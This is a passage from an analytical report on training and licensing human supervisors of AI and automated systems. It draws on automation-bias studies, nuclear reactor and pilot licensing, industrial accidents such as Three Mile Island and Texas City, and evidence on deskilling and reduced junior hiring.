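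Teaching people about one system's weak points has worked better, though with limits. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), participants judged road images with the help of an AI system. The participants and the AI were each about 79 percent accurate alone, but participants who used the AI without preparation reached only 77.2 percent. Others first took a short course that taught plain-language rules for which kinds of image to trust the AI on and which to judge themselves. Their accuracy was 5.4 percent higher than that of people who had not taken the course, while a simpler introduction brought no significant gain.

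The same method had no effect on a test of general knowledge, where the AI outperformed people by about 20 points. People working with the AI already did slightly better than the AI alone, so they had little to gain from learning when to overrule it. The value of such a course therefore depends on whether people are better than the system at some identifiable part of the job. The course can also go out of date quickly, since a supplier who retrains the system may change where it makes mistakes.

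Knowledge of the job protects most consistently against AI errors, though it may take many years to develop. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice cut the accuracy of moderately experienced readers from 81 to 25 percent, almost as much as it cut beginners' accuracy, and that only very experienced readers did noticeably better. Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 breast imaging residents, those further along in their training were much less likely to be misled by a wrong estimate.

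*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how professional tutors and lay people judged tutoring situations when some of the AI's labels were wrong. When shown a wrong label, tutors answered incorrectly 66 percent of the time and lay people 76 percent. On the same questions without any AI suggestion, the two groups did not differ significantly. The tutors' experience apparently helped them resist bad suggestions more than it helped them find the answer unaided, although they still usually answered incorrectly when the label was wrong.

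Experience alone is not enough for radiologists to catch AI errors either. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked a false finding in 14 others. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent where the AI had missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at the area where the cancer was, which gave them less chance to use their knowledge.

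None of these studies randomly assigned people to different levels of skill. Participants arrived with the skill they had, and advanced programmers may also be more careful or more interested in the task. One experiment comes closer to testing training in the job itself. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, researchers randomly divided 60 volunteers into three training groups and found that practice on bags without threats improved sensitivity. People who know what an ordinary bag looks like may notice anything that doesn't belong.

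Nobody can list every way an AI might fail in the future. Staged failures and planted errors prepare supervisors for the kinds of mistake a trainer has thought of. Knowing how equipment such as a distillation column normally behaves helps them with the other kinds.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some researchers have tried changing the order of work instead of training the worker. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues call this anchoring and list it among the biases that weaken supervision. In simple one-off decisions, making supervisors commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than AI explanations did, according to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Explanations can make people accept wrong advice more often. In five studies with 731 participants, they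 helped only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem.

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer has also failed in some studies. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment on judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three methods of this kind did nothing to reduce bias among 373 participants, especially those who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions findings that such prompts can make automation bias worse, and links them to alert fatigue among physicians. Results may conflict partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Committing to an answer helps when that answer is worth defending, but violence is so hard to predict that people may have little confidence in their first guess.

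The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in 21 percent of cases where the AI's rating contained a planted error and in 17 percent where it was correct. Mostly keeping to their own view protected them from the errors, but it also meant they gained little from the correct ratings. An employer who wants a second opinion on rare dangerous cases might accept that, but one who bought the AI because it is usually better than the staff would not.

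A prompt can instead come after the AI's answer and point to the doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial, in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score with a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived from ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Because they saw both cues, it is unclear how much each contributed.

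The traffic light presumably works because it shows people where to look, which the earlier physicians had to work out for themselves. But a supervisor who learns to check only the red and amber cases will miss errors that the other models share, and she will check less as more cases turn green. Training with such a signal should therefore include some wrong recommendations with a green light, for the same reason that the Berlin students needed a missed alarm.

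How much of this an employer can use depends on how much time supervisors have. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people checking an AI system's grading had 20 minutes for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. Deciding on each grade before seeing the AI's would have meant grading all 82 themselves. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer they expected the AI to grade badly.

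An operator at the Kawasaki refinery can't write down her own settings for 13 valves before the controller moves them, but she could predict the temperatures and levels ten minutes ahead and then compare her prediction with what happened. Though none of these experiments tested that exercise, it would be easy to do during a quiet shift, give her immediate feedback from the plant's instruments, and require her to keep forming her own opinion of the process.

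## Simulators, licences and repeat testing in control rooms and cockpits

Practising on staged failures made the Berlin students much better at noticing faults that an automatic aid had missed. American reactor operators and airline pilots have had to practise this way for decades to keep their licences. Both jobs consist largely of watching automatic systems, and regulators in both fields decide how much practice is enough, who judges it and how long it counts.

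### A licence for one reactor

Anyone who works the controls of an American nuclear power reactor needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The only exceptions are trainees supervised by a licensed operator and some people who load fuel. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* reproduces these rules, which form Part 55 of the federal nuclear regulations.

Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, a plant has to analyse what its operators do, derive learning objectives from the analysis, build the training on those objectives, and test whether trainees meet them. It then has to revise the training according to how its graduates perform at work. German training regulations have no such step and can stay unchanged for 20 years. The NRC took this "systems approach to training" from the Department of Defense. Section 50.120 of the NRC's regulations extends it to other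 staff, such as the instrument and control technicians whom operators call when they suspect a fault in the controls.

Trainee reactor operators usually spend well over a year studying reactor physics and their plant's systems and procedures, in the classroom, in the plant and on a simulator. The simulator copies their plant's control room, and a computer model of the reactor drives the instruments. Before applying for a licence, a trainee must carry out at least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power or reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die down), either on the simulator or on the real reactor.

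Candidates have to pass both the written examination and the operating test. The written examination samples 14 subjects, including how the control and safety systems fail. The operating test consists of a plant walk-through and a simulator session, in which candidates have to interpret alarms, control the plant in abnormal and emergency conditions, and work as part of a crew. Since 1999, plants have been allowed to draft the tests themselves, subject to approval. But when it prepared that change, the NRC (1998) had its own examiners keep running and grading the simulator and walk-through parts. Someone who fails can reapply after two months, then after six, and after that only every two years.

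The licence covers one plant and the controls specified in the licence. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves her employer. To keep it active, she must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter in a licensed position. If she falls short, she has to work 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before she may return to the controls. She also takes an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which may last no more than two years. The plant normally gives these repeat tests, but the NRC can give its own. The NRC also inspects shift records to check whether operators were active (NRC, 2025).

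The regulation lists 27 situations for operators to practise in continuing training, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. The situations include changing the reactor's power with the control rods in manual, regulating feedwater by hand, and dealing with a loss of coolant, a failed nuclear instrument or a malfunctioning automatic controller. A plant may replace the list with a programme based on its own job analysis if the NRC approves.

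An employer who had to interpret "necessary competence" under the EU's AI Act could learn a lot from this list. The shift requirement is less impressive, since an operator can meet it by watching a steady reactor for 56 hours a quarter without making a difficult decision. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement against an alternative. Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors have fallen from several per reactor per year around 1980 to fewer than one, but better equipment and maintenance account for some of that.

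### What Three Mile Island changed

The operators on duty at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 all held valid licences. Early that morning the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A panel indicator showed only that the signal holding the valve open had ended, but the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

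Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, appeared to be rising. The operators had learned in training never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found the operators' training greatly deficient. Their simulator could not show the pressuriser filling while the reactor's pressure fell, the pattern that misled them during the accident. Their training also didn't cover several failures happening at once. Candidates could fail the parts of the licensing examination on emergency procedures and still pass on their average mark. Similarly, candidates in the examination for German chemical plant operators can still fail the paper on process control and pass overall.

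In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the same sort of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos urging better instructions, but nothing reached the Three Mile Island crew.

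The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of 1979. Its accrediting board first met formally in August 1983 and accredited five training programmes at the Oconee plant, according to the NRC. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures. Crews used to have to identify an accident before they could look up the response. The new procedures let them respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, and keep the core cool before anyone knew the cause. The current version of Part 55, which includes rules on simulators, dates from 1987.

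Training rules for the wider workforce took much longer. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the NRC to regulate the training of plant workers (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Worker Training*). The NRC's staff drafted a rule in 1984, but the commission chose to rely on the industry's voluntary accreditation until a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this did not satisfy the act. The NRC issued its final rule, *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*, in 1993, fourteen years after the Three Mile Island accident.

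### Reactors that do not depend on their operators

Part 53, a new and optional set of rules for licensing reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). It divides plants into two classes. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" meets the safety criteria without relying on anyone to act in an accident. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", and its operators still need individual licences.

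At a self-reliant plant, "generally licensed reactor operators" replace operators whom the NRC licenses individually. Under a general licence, the regulation itself authorises everyone who meets its conditions. Any of these operators may also direct the others, which requires a senior licence at an interaction-dependent plant (eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*). Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that this reduces the need for licences tied to one site. Training remains compulsory, and Part 53 still requires the systems approach for supervisors, technicians and other operating staff.

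The case for the change is that a licensing test should measure something that safety depends on. If a reactor cools itself whatever the crew does, grading the crew's response to a loss of coolant adds cost and little protection. Officials expect Part 53 to simplify licensing and reduce its burdens, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Site-specific licences for every operator would be a serious obstacle for a company that wants to install dozens of small reactors. Bainbridge accepted the same principle when she exempted plants that can shut themselves down.

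The drawback is that safety now depends on putting the plant in the right class, and the classification rests on the designers' analysis of accidents for a type of reactor that may have little operating history. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reviewed several such designs in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) and found little evidence that they would be significantly safer than existing reactors. At Three Mile Island, the automatic cooling worked until operators interfered with it. To show that a plant needs no help from its operators, a designer therefore also has to show that they can't make an accident worse.

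The NRC is loosening its rules for conventional plants too. It has already merged the test of general reactor knowledge into the plant-specific examination (NRC, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026). In September 2026 it proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, as part of a broad overhaul that would also apply to existing reactors (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). A separate proposal for microreactors invited comments on remote and autonomous operation (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*). A remote operator of several autonomous reactors would have a job much like a Waymo assistant's, but mistakes could do more harm.

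Regulators could sort AI systems in the same way, by whether safety depends on a person stepping in. The AI Act sorts them mainly by what they are for.

### Texas City

Operators of American chemical plants and refineries need no federal licence, although these sites can do as much damage as many licensed activities. OSHA's process safety rule requires employers to train operators, repeat the training at least every three years, and record how they checked that operators understood it, but lets employers choose the method of checking.

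On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower. For about three hours they pumped liquid in while the outlet was closed. The tower was 170 feet tall and normally held a few feet of liquid at the bottom. The level instrument could not measure anything above roughly 10 feet, and its faulty reading slowly fell as the tower filled. Liquid overflowed through a vent and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing fifteen people and injuring about 180.

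The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but doesn't issue rules, found in its 2007 report that BP had cut the refinery's central training staff from 28 people to 8, and that operators had no simulator on which to practise start-ups and other abnormal situations. Much of their training took place at a computer. The person at the control panel was running three units and had worked 12-hour shifts for weeks without a day off. The board recommended face-to-face training by people who knew the process and could judge whether an operator was competent, along with simulators or similar tools for abnormal situations.

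A licence might not have prevented the explosion. The instrument was faulty, a separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and trailers full of contractors stood too close to the tower. Operators had also learned on the real plant that they could let the level rise above the instrument's range, because they had done so in most start-ups over the previous five years without an accident. An outside examiner watching them start the tower in a simulator would probably have noticed the habit. I think this is the best argument for testing people outside their own workplace, since colleagues on the same shift have come to see the deviation as normal.

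### Airline pilots

Besides her general licence, an airline pilot needs a type rating, which is an approval to fly one type of aircraft. She earns it mostly in a full flight simulator, a moving replica of the cockpit. It is realistic enough that an experienced pilot may make her first landing in the real aircraft with passengers on board, next to a training captain. In Europe she has to pass a check every year to keep the rating, and her airline checks her every six months. The aviation authority authorises the examiners, but they often work for the airline.

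| | US reactor operator | European airline pilot | US chemical plant operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence covers | One plant, for six years | One aircraft type, renewed yearly | No licence |
| First practical test | NRC examiners | Examiner authorised by the authority | Employer's choice |
| Minimum recent practice | 56 or 60 hours on shift per quarter | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | None |
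| Repeat testing | Operating test yearly, written examination every two years or less | Simulator check every six months | Refresher training every three years |

For a long time these checks concentrated on a familiar set of emergencies, especially engine failure on take-off. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, as designed. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost their lift, and he kept pulling. The aircraft fell into the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators reported in 2012 that the two co-pilots, who were at the controls, had received no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

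Regulators responded by requiring training in how to prevent and recover from a loss of control. The United States, prompted mainly by another stall accident that year near Buffalo, adopted a rule in 2013 that requires airline pilots to practise full stalls in simulators. Since December 2019, Europe has required new airline pilots to take a course that includes at least three hours in a real aeroplane. Simulators had to be improved before pilots could practise full stalls in them, because manufacturers had built the aerodynamic models from test flights that stopped at about the point where a stall begins. Beyond that point the simulator's behaviour was partly guesswork, so a pilot could have practised a recovery that didn't match the real aircraft.

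Practice can also become too predictable. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on the same abnormal events, presented both as they usually are in training and unexpectedly. The pilots handled the events well in the usual training format. When the events came unexpectedly, responses varied a great deal, and some pilots were slow to recognise what was happening. A yearly check on a known list of events may therefore overstate how well a supervisor would handle an unexpected one.

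In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. The specifications mainly concern how developers show that a system is fit for use, and they create no licence for the people who supervise it.

In Opinion 01/2026, which is not about AI, EASA proposed rules for the airline staff on the ground who plan flights, monitor them and help to decide whether they continue. These jobs differ so much between airlines that people with the same qualifications can have different responsibilities, according to Halldale's *EASA Puts Operational Control Competence in the Spotlight* (2026). American dispatchers need an authorisation from their regulator, but EASA does not license their European counterparts. Under the proposal, airlines would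 have to identify who does this work, define their decision-making authority in an approved manual, and give them initial and refresher training in which they demonstrate their competence.

This is a more realistic model than a reactor licence for most AI supervisors, because it requires defined authority and evidence of competence but not a state examiner for every control room.

### Failures nobody has seen

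A simulator contains only what its builders put into it, as the crews at Three Mile Island discovered, but it can produce situations that have never occurred at any plant. If it models the physics of the process, an instructor can combine a failed thermometer, a stuck valve and an unusual feed, and the simulator will calculate what happens next.

With AI, instructors don't have to imitate the automatic system, because they can run the real controller's software on the simulated plant and show trainees the mistakes it actually makes there. This can mislead trainees if the controller learned on a simulator, as Yokkaichi's did. A controller performs best in the conditions it was trained in, and its worst errors are likely to come where the simulator and the plant differ. Trainees who use the same simulator will see the controller at its best and may conclude that it rarely needs watching. A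 training centre should use a separately built model, or alter the original one until the controller starts to fail.

Simulator exercises will still leave out some failures, and two practices from the nuclear industry help with those. The first is symptom-based procedures, which work without a diagnosis, so an operator can learn to bring a column back to a safe temperature whether the sensor or the AI is at fault. The second is a shared, compulsory record of failures, since many that are new to one crew have already happened to another. Instructors could turn a record of AI failures into exercises. A similar record of reactor failures would have prepared the operators at Three Mile Island, which the memos about an earlier failure at Davis-Besse did not do.

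### When the software changes

A licence tied to one system works for reactors because reactors change slowly. They are refuelled roughly every 18 to 24 months, and any simulator that trainees use for their required control actions must then model the new core. Requalification rules also require operators to know about changes to the plant's design and procedures.

American regulators grade the difference between two versions of the same aircraft type from A, which pilots can cover by reading, to E, which requires a new type rating. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Pilots already rated on the previous 737 needed only a short computer course. In October 2018 and March 2019, two MAX aircraft crashed after faulty sensor data triggered the software, killing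 346 people. The regulator then required simulator training before the aircraft returned to service.

Boeing had a strong motive to call the change small. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of 1 million dollars per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. Suppliers of AI systems will have similar incentives, since customers prefer updates that don't take staff off shift for training.

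An AI update is harder to grade than a new aircraft part, because the screen may look the same after the supplier has retrained the network. One possible method is to run the old and new versions through the same several thousand recorded and simulated situations and compare their actions. If the actions differ only slightly, a notice to supervisors may be enough. If the new version fails in different places, supervisors should practise on those failures before it goes live. This method will miss any change that appears only outside the test situations, so it would be reasonable to require supervisors to do some fresh practice each time the network is retrained.

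Frequent updates would make a licence for one version unworkable. If a system changed every month, a supervisor who took an annual test would be tested on only one version in twelve. A regulator could instead license her for the process she supervises, such as distillation, and require her employer to record separately that she has trained on the current version. The licence would then not need to change with each update, because the physics of the process stays the same.

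### What it costs

Most of the cost of training is staff time. Suppose a control-room operator works 1,800 hours a year. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 4.9 people. Crews at American reactors commonly spend about one week in six in training, which would leave each person 1,500 hours for the control room and raise the number of people needed to about 5.8. The training therefore costs almost one extra salary for every seat, not counting instructors or the simulator. A full flight simulator costs about 10 million dollars.

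The NRC estimates that Part 55 also requires 171,299 hours of reporting and record-keeping a year across 94 respondents. That is about 1,800 hours each, or roughly the work of one full-time employee.

Whether a simulator is worth the money depends on the size of the accident it might prevent. To use invented figures, a refinery that spent 2 million dollars a year on a simulator and its staff would break even if this cut the yearly chance of a 2-billion-dollar accident by 0.1 percentage points. A loss of that size is plausible, since BP set aside about 1.6 billion dollars for compensation after Texas City. A company whose AI sorts job applications could never justify such a programme on those grounds, but it could afford to have staff spend an hour a month working through past cases with known errors.

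Small chemical firms run dangerous processes with few operators. Even if several firms shared a simulator hall, each would need a model of its own plant, which is the expensive part. A generic model of a distillation column would teach the principles, but operators would have to learn the peculiarities of their site on the plant itself.

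## How supervisors gain and keep the underlying skill when AI does the work

The job knowledge that helps people catch AI errors comes mostly from junior work, which AI can now do. A new lawyer learns what a normal contract looks like by reading hundreds of routine ones before anyone asks for her opinion. If AI reads them from her first day, she may never become good enough to check its work. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes this from skill decay in experts, which it calls deskilling. A training pipeline has to deal with both problems.

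### Trainee surgeons and the robot

Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs the trainee. The trainee starts with simple steps such as closing the wound and works up to delicate dissection. A surgical robot has four arms, and one surgeon can control all of them from a console, so the trainee sits at a second console and mostly watches.

Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared robotic and traditional surgery in *Shadow Learning* (2018). He observed surgery at five sites over two years and did interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. His *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020) describes a senior trainee who would be lucky to operate for 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic procedure. If she slipped, the surgeon could tap a screen to take back control. Trainees got ten to twenty times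 less practice in robotic surgery than in traditional surgery, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). They still finished with a licence to use the robot.

A minority of trainees became competent by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training, and rehearsed with simulators and videos. They operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Some trainees in urology, where surgeons had the most experience with robots, rotated into departments whose senior surgeons knew the robot less well and so let them operate. Beane thought these habits left the profession with overspecialised surgeons and too few experts. The research rests on observation and interviews at elite hospitals, so it is better evidence of how trainees lost practice than of how much skill they lost.

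The surgical robot makes no decisions, but trainees still lost practice because surgeons no longer needed their help. An AI system can have the same effect even if it isn't very capable.

Beane also describes an investment bank, studied by Callen Anthony of New York University, where junior analysts pulled reports from software and passed them to senior partners to interpret. One group instead did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and made mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how to value a company. The group also discovered that software packages everyone had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations billions of dollars apart, which the juniors who only passed on reports had no reason to notice.

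### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026) used a randomised experiment to test how AI affects learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

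The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups' quiz scores differed most on finding errors, the skill a supervisor needs most. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

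Scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
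| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may just have been people who ask better questions. Still, the first and last rows are suggestive, because both groups let the AI write the code, but the last group then spent a few more minutes making sure they understood it. An instructor could require every trainee to take that extra step.

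The quiz also came right after the tasks, so the experiment didn't measure what the programmers would have known months later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which do more of the work and don't require the user to think of questions. They also cite a study of consultants without technical training, who did better at data science with AI but lost that advantage without it.

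### Fewer beginners

Some people will get no chance to learn the work, even badly, because nobody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15 percent gap a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than job losses, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

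How much of this is due to AI is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that interest rates rose in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and American tax rules changed. It adds that studies controlling for conditions at each firm find an effect of AI only in recent data, if at all. *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가* (Lee, 2026), which compares Korean and American data, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York finding that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT was released.

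Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede much of this. The gap they find shrinks when they account for education and is larger than in national surveys, and the exposed occupations were already on a somewhat different path before 2022. They don't present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than help with them. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. AI probably explains a growing part of the fall, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much.

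The cause of the fall in junior hiring matters for the supply of supervisors because it determines how long the fall will last. Hiring should recover if the cause is high interest rates, but there is no reason to expect a recovery if the cause is AI doing junior employees' work. The figures come largely from office occupations such as software development and customer service, so they are weak evidence about control rooms, where a company has to fill every shift whatever the state of the economy.

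### When a firm still gains from training a beginner

Firms are reluctant to pay for training in skills that a worker can take to a competitor, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified. Junior work used to solve it. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill 400 to 600 dollars an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts, so it recovers the cost of training her before she can leave. When AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm loses the billable work that covered her training.

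Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. In their model, AI increases how much a beginner must know before she is worth anything to the firm. It may also increase what a fully trained person can do. Their central result is that training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI if a trained person's output is more than *e* (about 2.72) times that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

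A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee earns almost nothing during her training but can leave at any time and earn what her skill is worth. To keep her, the firm has to teach gradually, so that finishing is always worth at least as much to her as leaving. If a trained worker produces *Y* a year and both sides discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, the most a trainee with *s* years of training left can produce without being better off leaving is

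output = *Y* / *e*^(*rs*)

Over a training period of *T* years, the firm's total gain, discounted to the start, is

gain = *T* × *Y* / *e*^(*rT*)

This is largest when the training length *T* equals 1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 25 percent, the best length is four years, and the trainee starts at *Y*/*e*, or about 37 percent of an expert's output.

AI that can only match someone below that level doesn't change this calculation. If AI matches a novice who produces 50 percent of an expert's output, training has to start at 50 percent. It then lasts about 2.8 years, and the firm gains 6 percent less. If AI matches someone at 80 percent, training shrinks to about 11 months and the firm's gain halves. The harm is therefore small just past the threshold and grows as AI catches up with the expert. If AI makes the expert more productive too, the ratio may not fall.

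The model fits a law firm better than a chemical plant. A German apprentice gets her certificate only if she stays to the end, so her employer has less reason to ration what it teaches. The model also counts only what people produce, not the accidents they prevent, so a firm that followed it could train too few supervisors even if the ratio were well above *e*.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) discusses several ways to preserve the bargain. Trainees could accept lower pay for some years after they qualify, or governments could subsidise their training. Rayo prefers better schooling, so that beginners start work above the AI's level and know general principles that help them judge its output. Schools could do that for much of chemistry or law, but they could not provide the three to five years of experience that German operators thought it took to master a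 plant.

### What fades without practice

People who already have the skill can lose it, though measurements differ on how quickly and which parts. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

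That is a large drop for three months, and what it measures matters to patients. But the study used past records without random assignment, so a change in the patients, the season or an existing trend could explain some of it. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it.

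The two studies can be compared using odds, the number of patients with a finding divided by the number without. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level after adjustment. In Norway, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. A drop as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, and it counted polyps by size without checking whether they were adenomas. The Polish doctors worked in clinics that had just begun to use AI routinely, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors search less carefully without AI when they expect to have it back, which would be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill.

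NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven et al., 2014) found that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

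This result partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual skill to fade. Airline pilots practise hand flying intensively before they rely on an autopilot, so the result offers no reassurance about people who learned the manual skill badly or not at all. For qualified operators, it suggests spending refresher time mainly on diagnosis and on working out the state of the process without the usual displays.

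Refresher training can take several forms, some much cheaper than a simulator session. *Counteracting skill decay* (Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, 2014) compared four of them in a simulated process control task. Such an experiment can rank methods over a period of weeks, but it can't show how often an operator who has run a plant for ten years needs a refresher, because people who learn a task in a laboratory have learned far less and had far less time to forget it.

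### Working without the AI

People keep a skill by using it, and airlines have had official advice to this effect for years. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the US aviation regulator has told airlines that pilots must maintain manual skills and keep checking whether the automation's output is reasonable. Guidance from the airlines' own association, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, recommends regular manual flying and warns that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft. The orthopaedic article proposes the same approach for surgeons, with periodic assessment of what they can do unaided. Neither the advice nor the proposal is supported by a trial showing how much practice is enough.

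At a plant like Yokkaichi, the regular manual control that Bainbridge recommended would use little extra steam. If operators worked the valves by hand in one shift out of twenty, the 40 percent saving in steam would fall to 38 percent. Someone who works 225 eight-hour shifts a year would then get about 11 shifts of manual practice. Manual control might also disturb the column more often, so the company would want to start with quiet days and move to more difficult ones later.

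In medicine, AI-free days do the least harm to patients when the doctors are experienced, but those doctors also need the practice least. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would lose little. The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of patients without AI and 39.5 percent with it. In every 100 unaided examinations, the AI might have helped them find polyps in about eight more patients. A hospital could reduce the harm by having a senior doctor watch, or by showing the AI's markings only to a colleague who speaks up if the trainee misses something.

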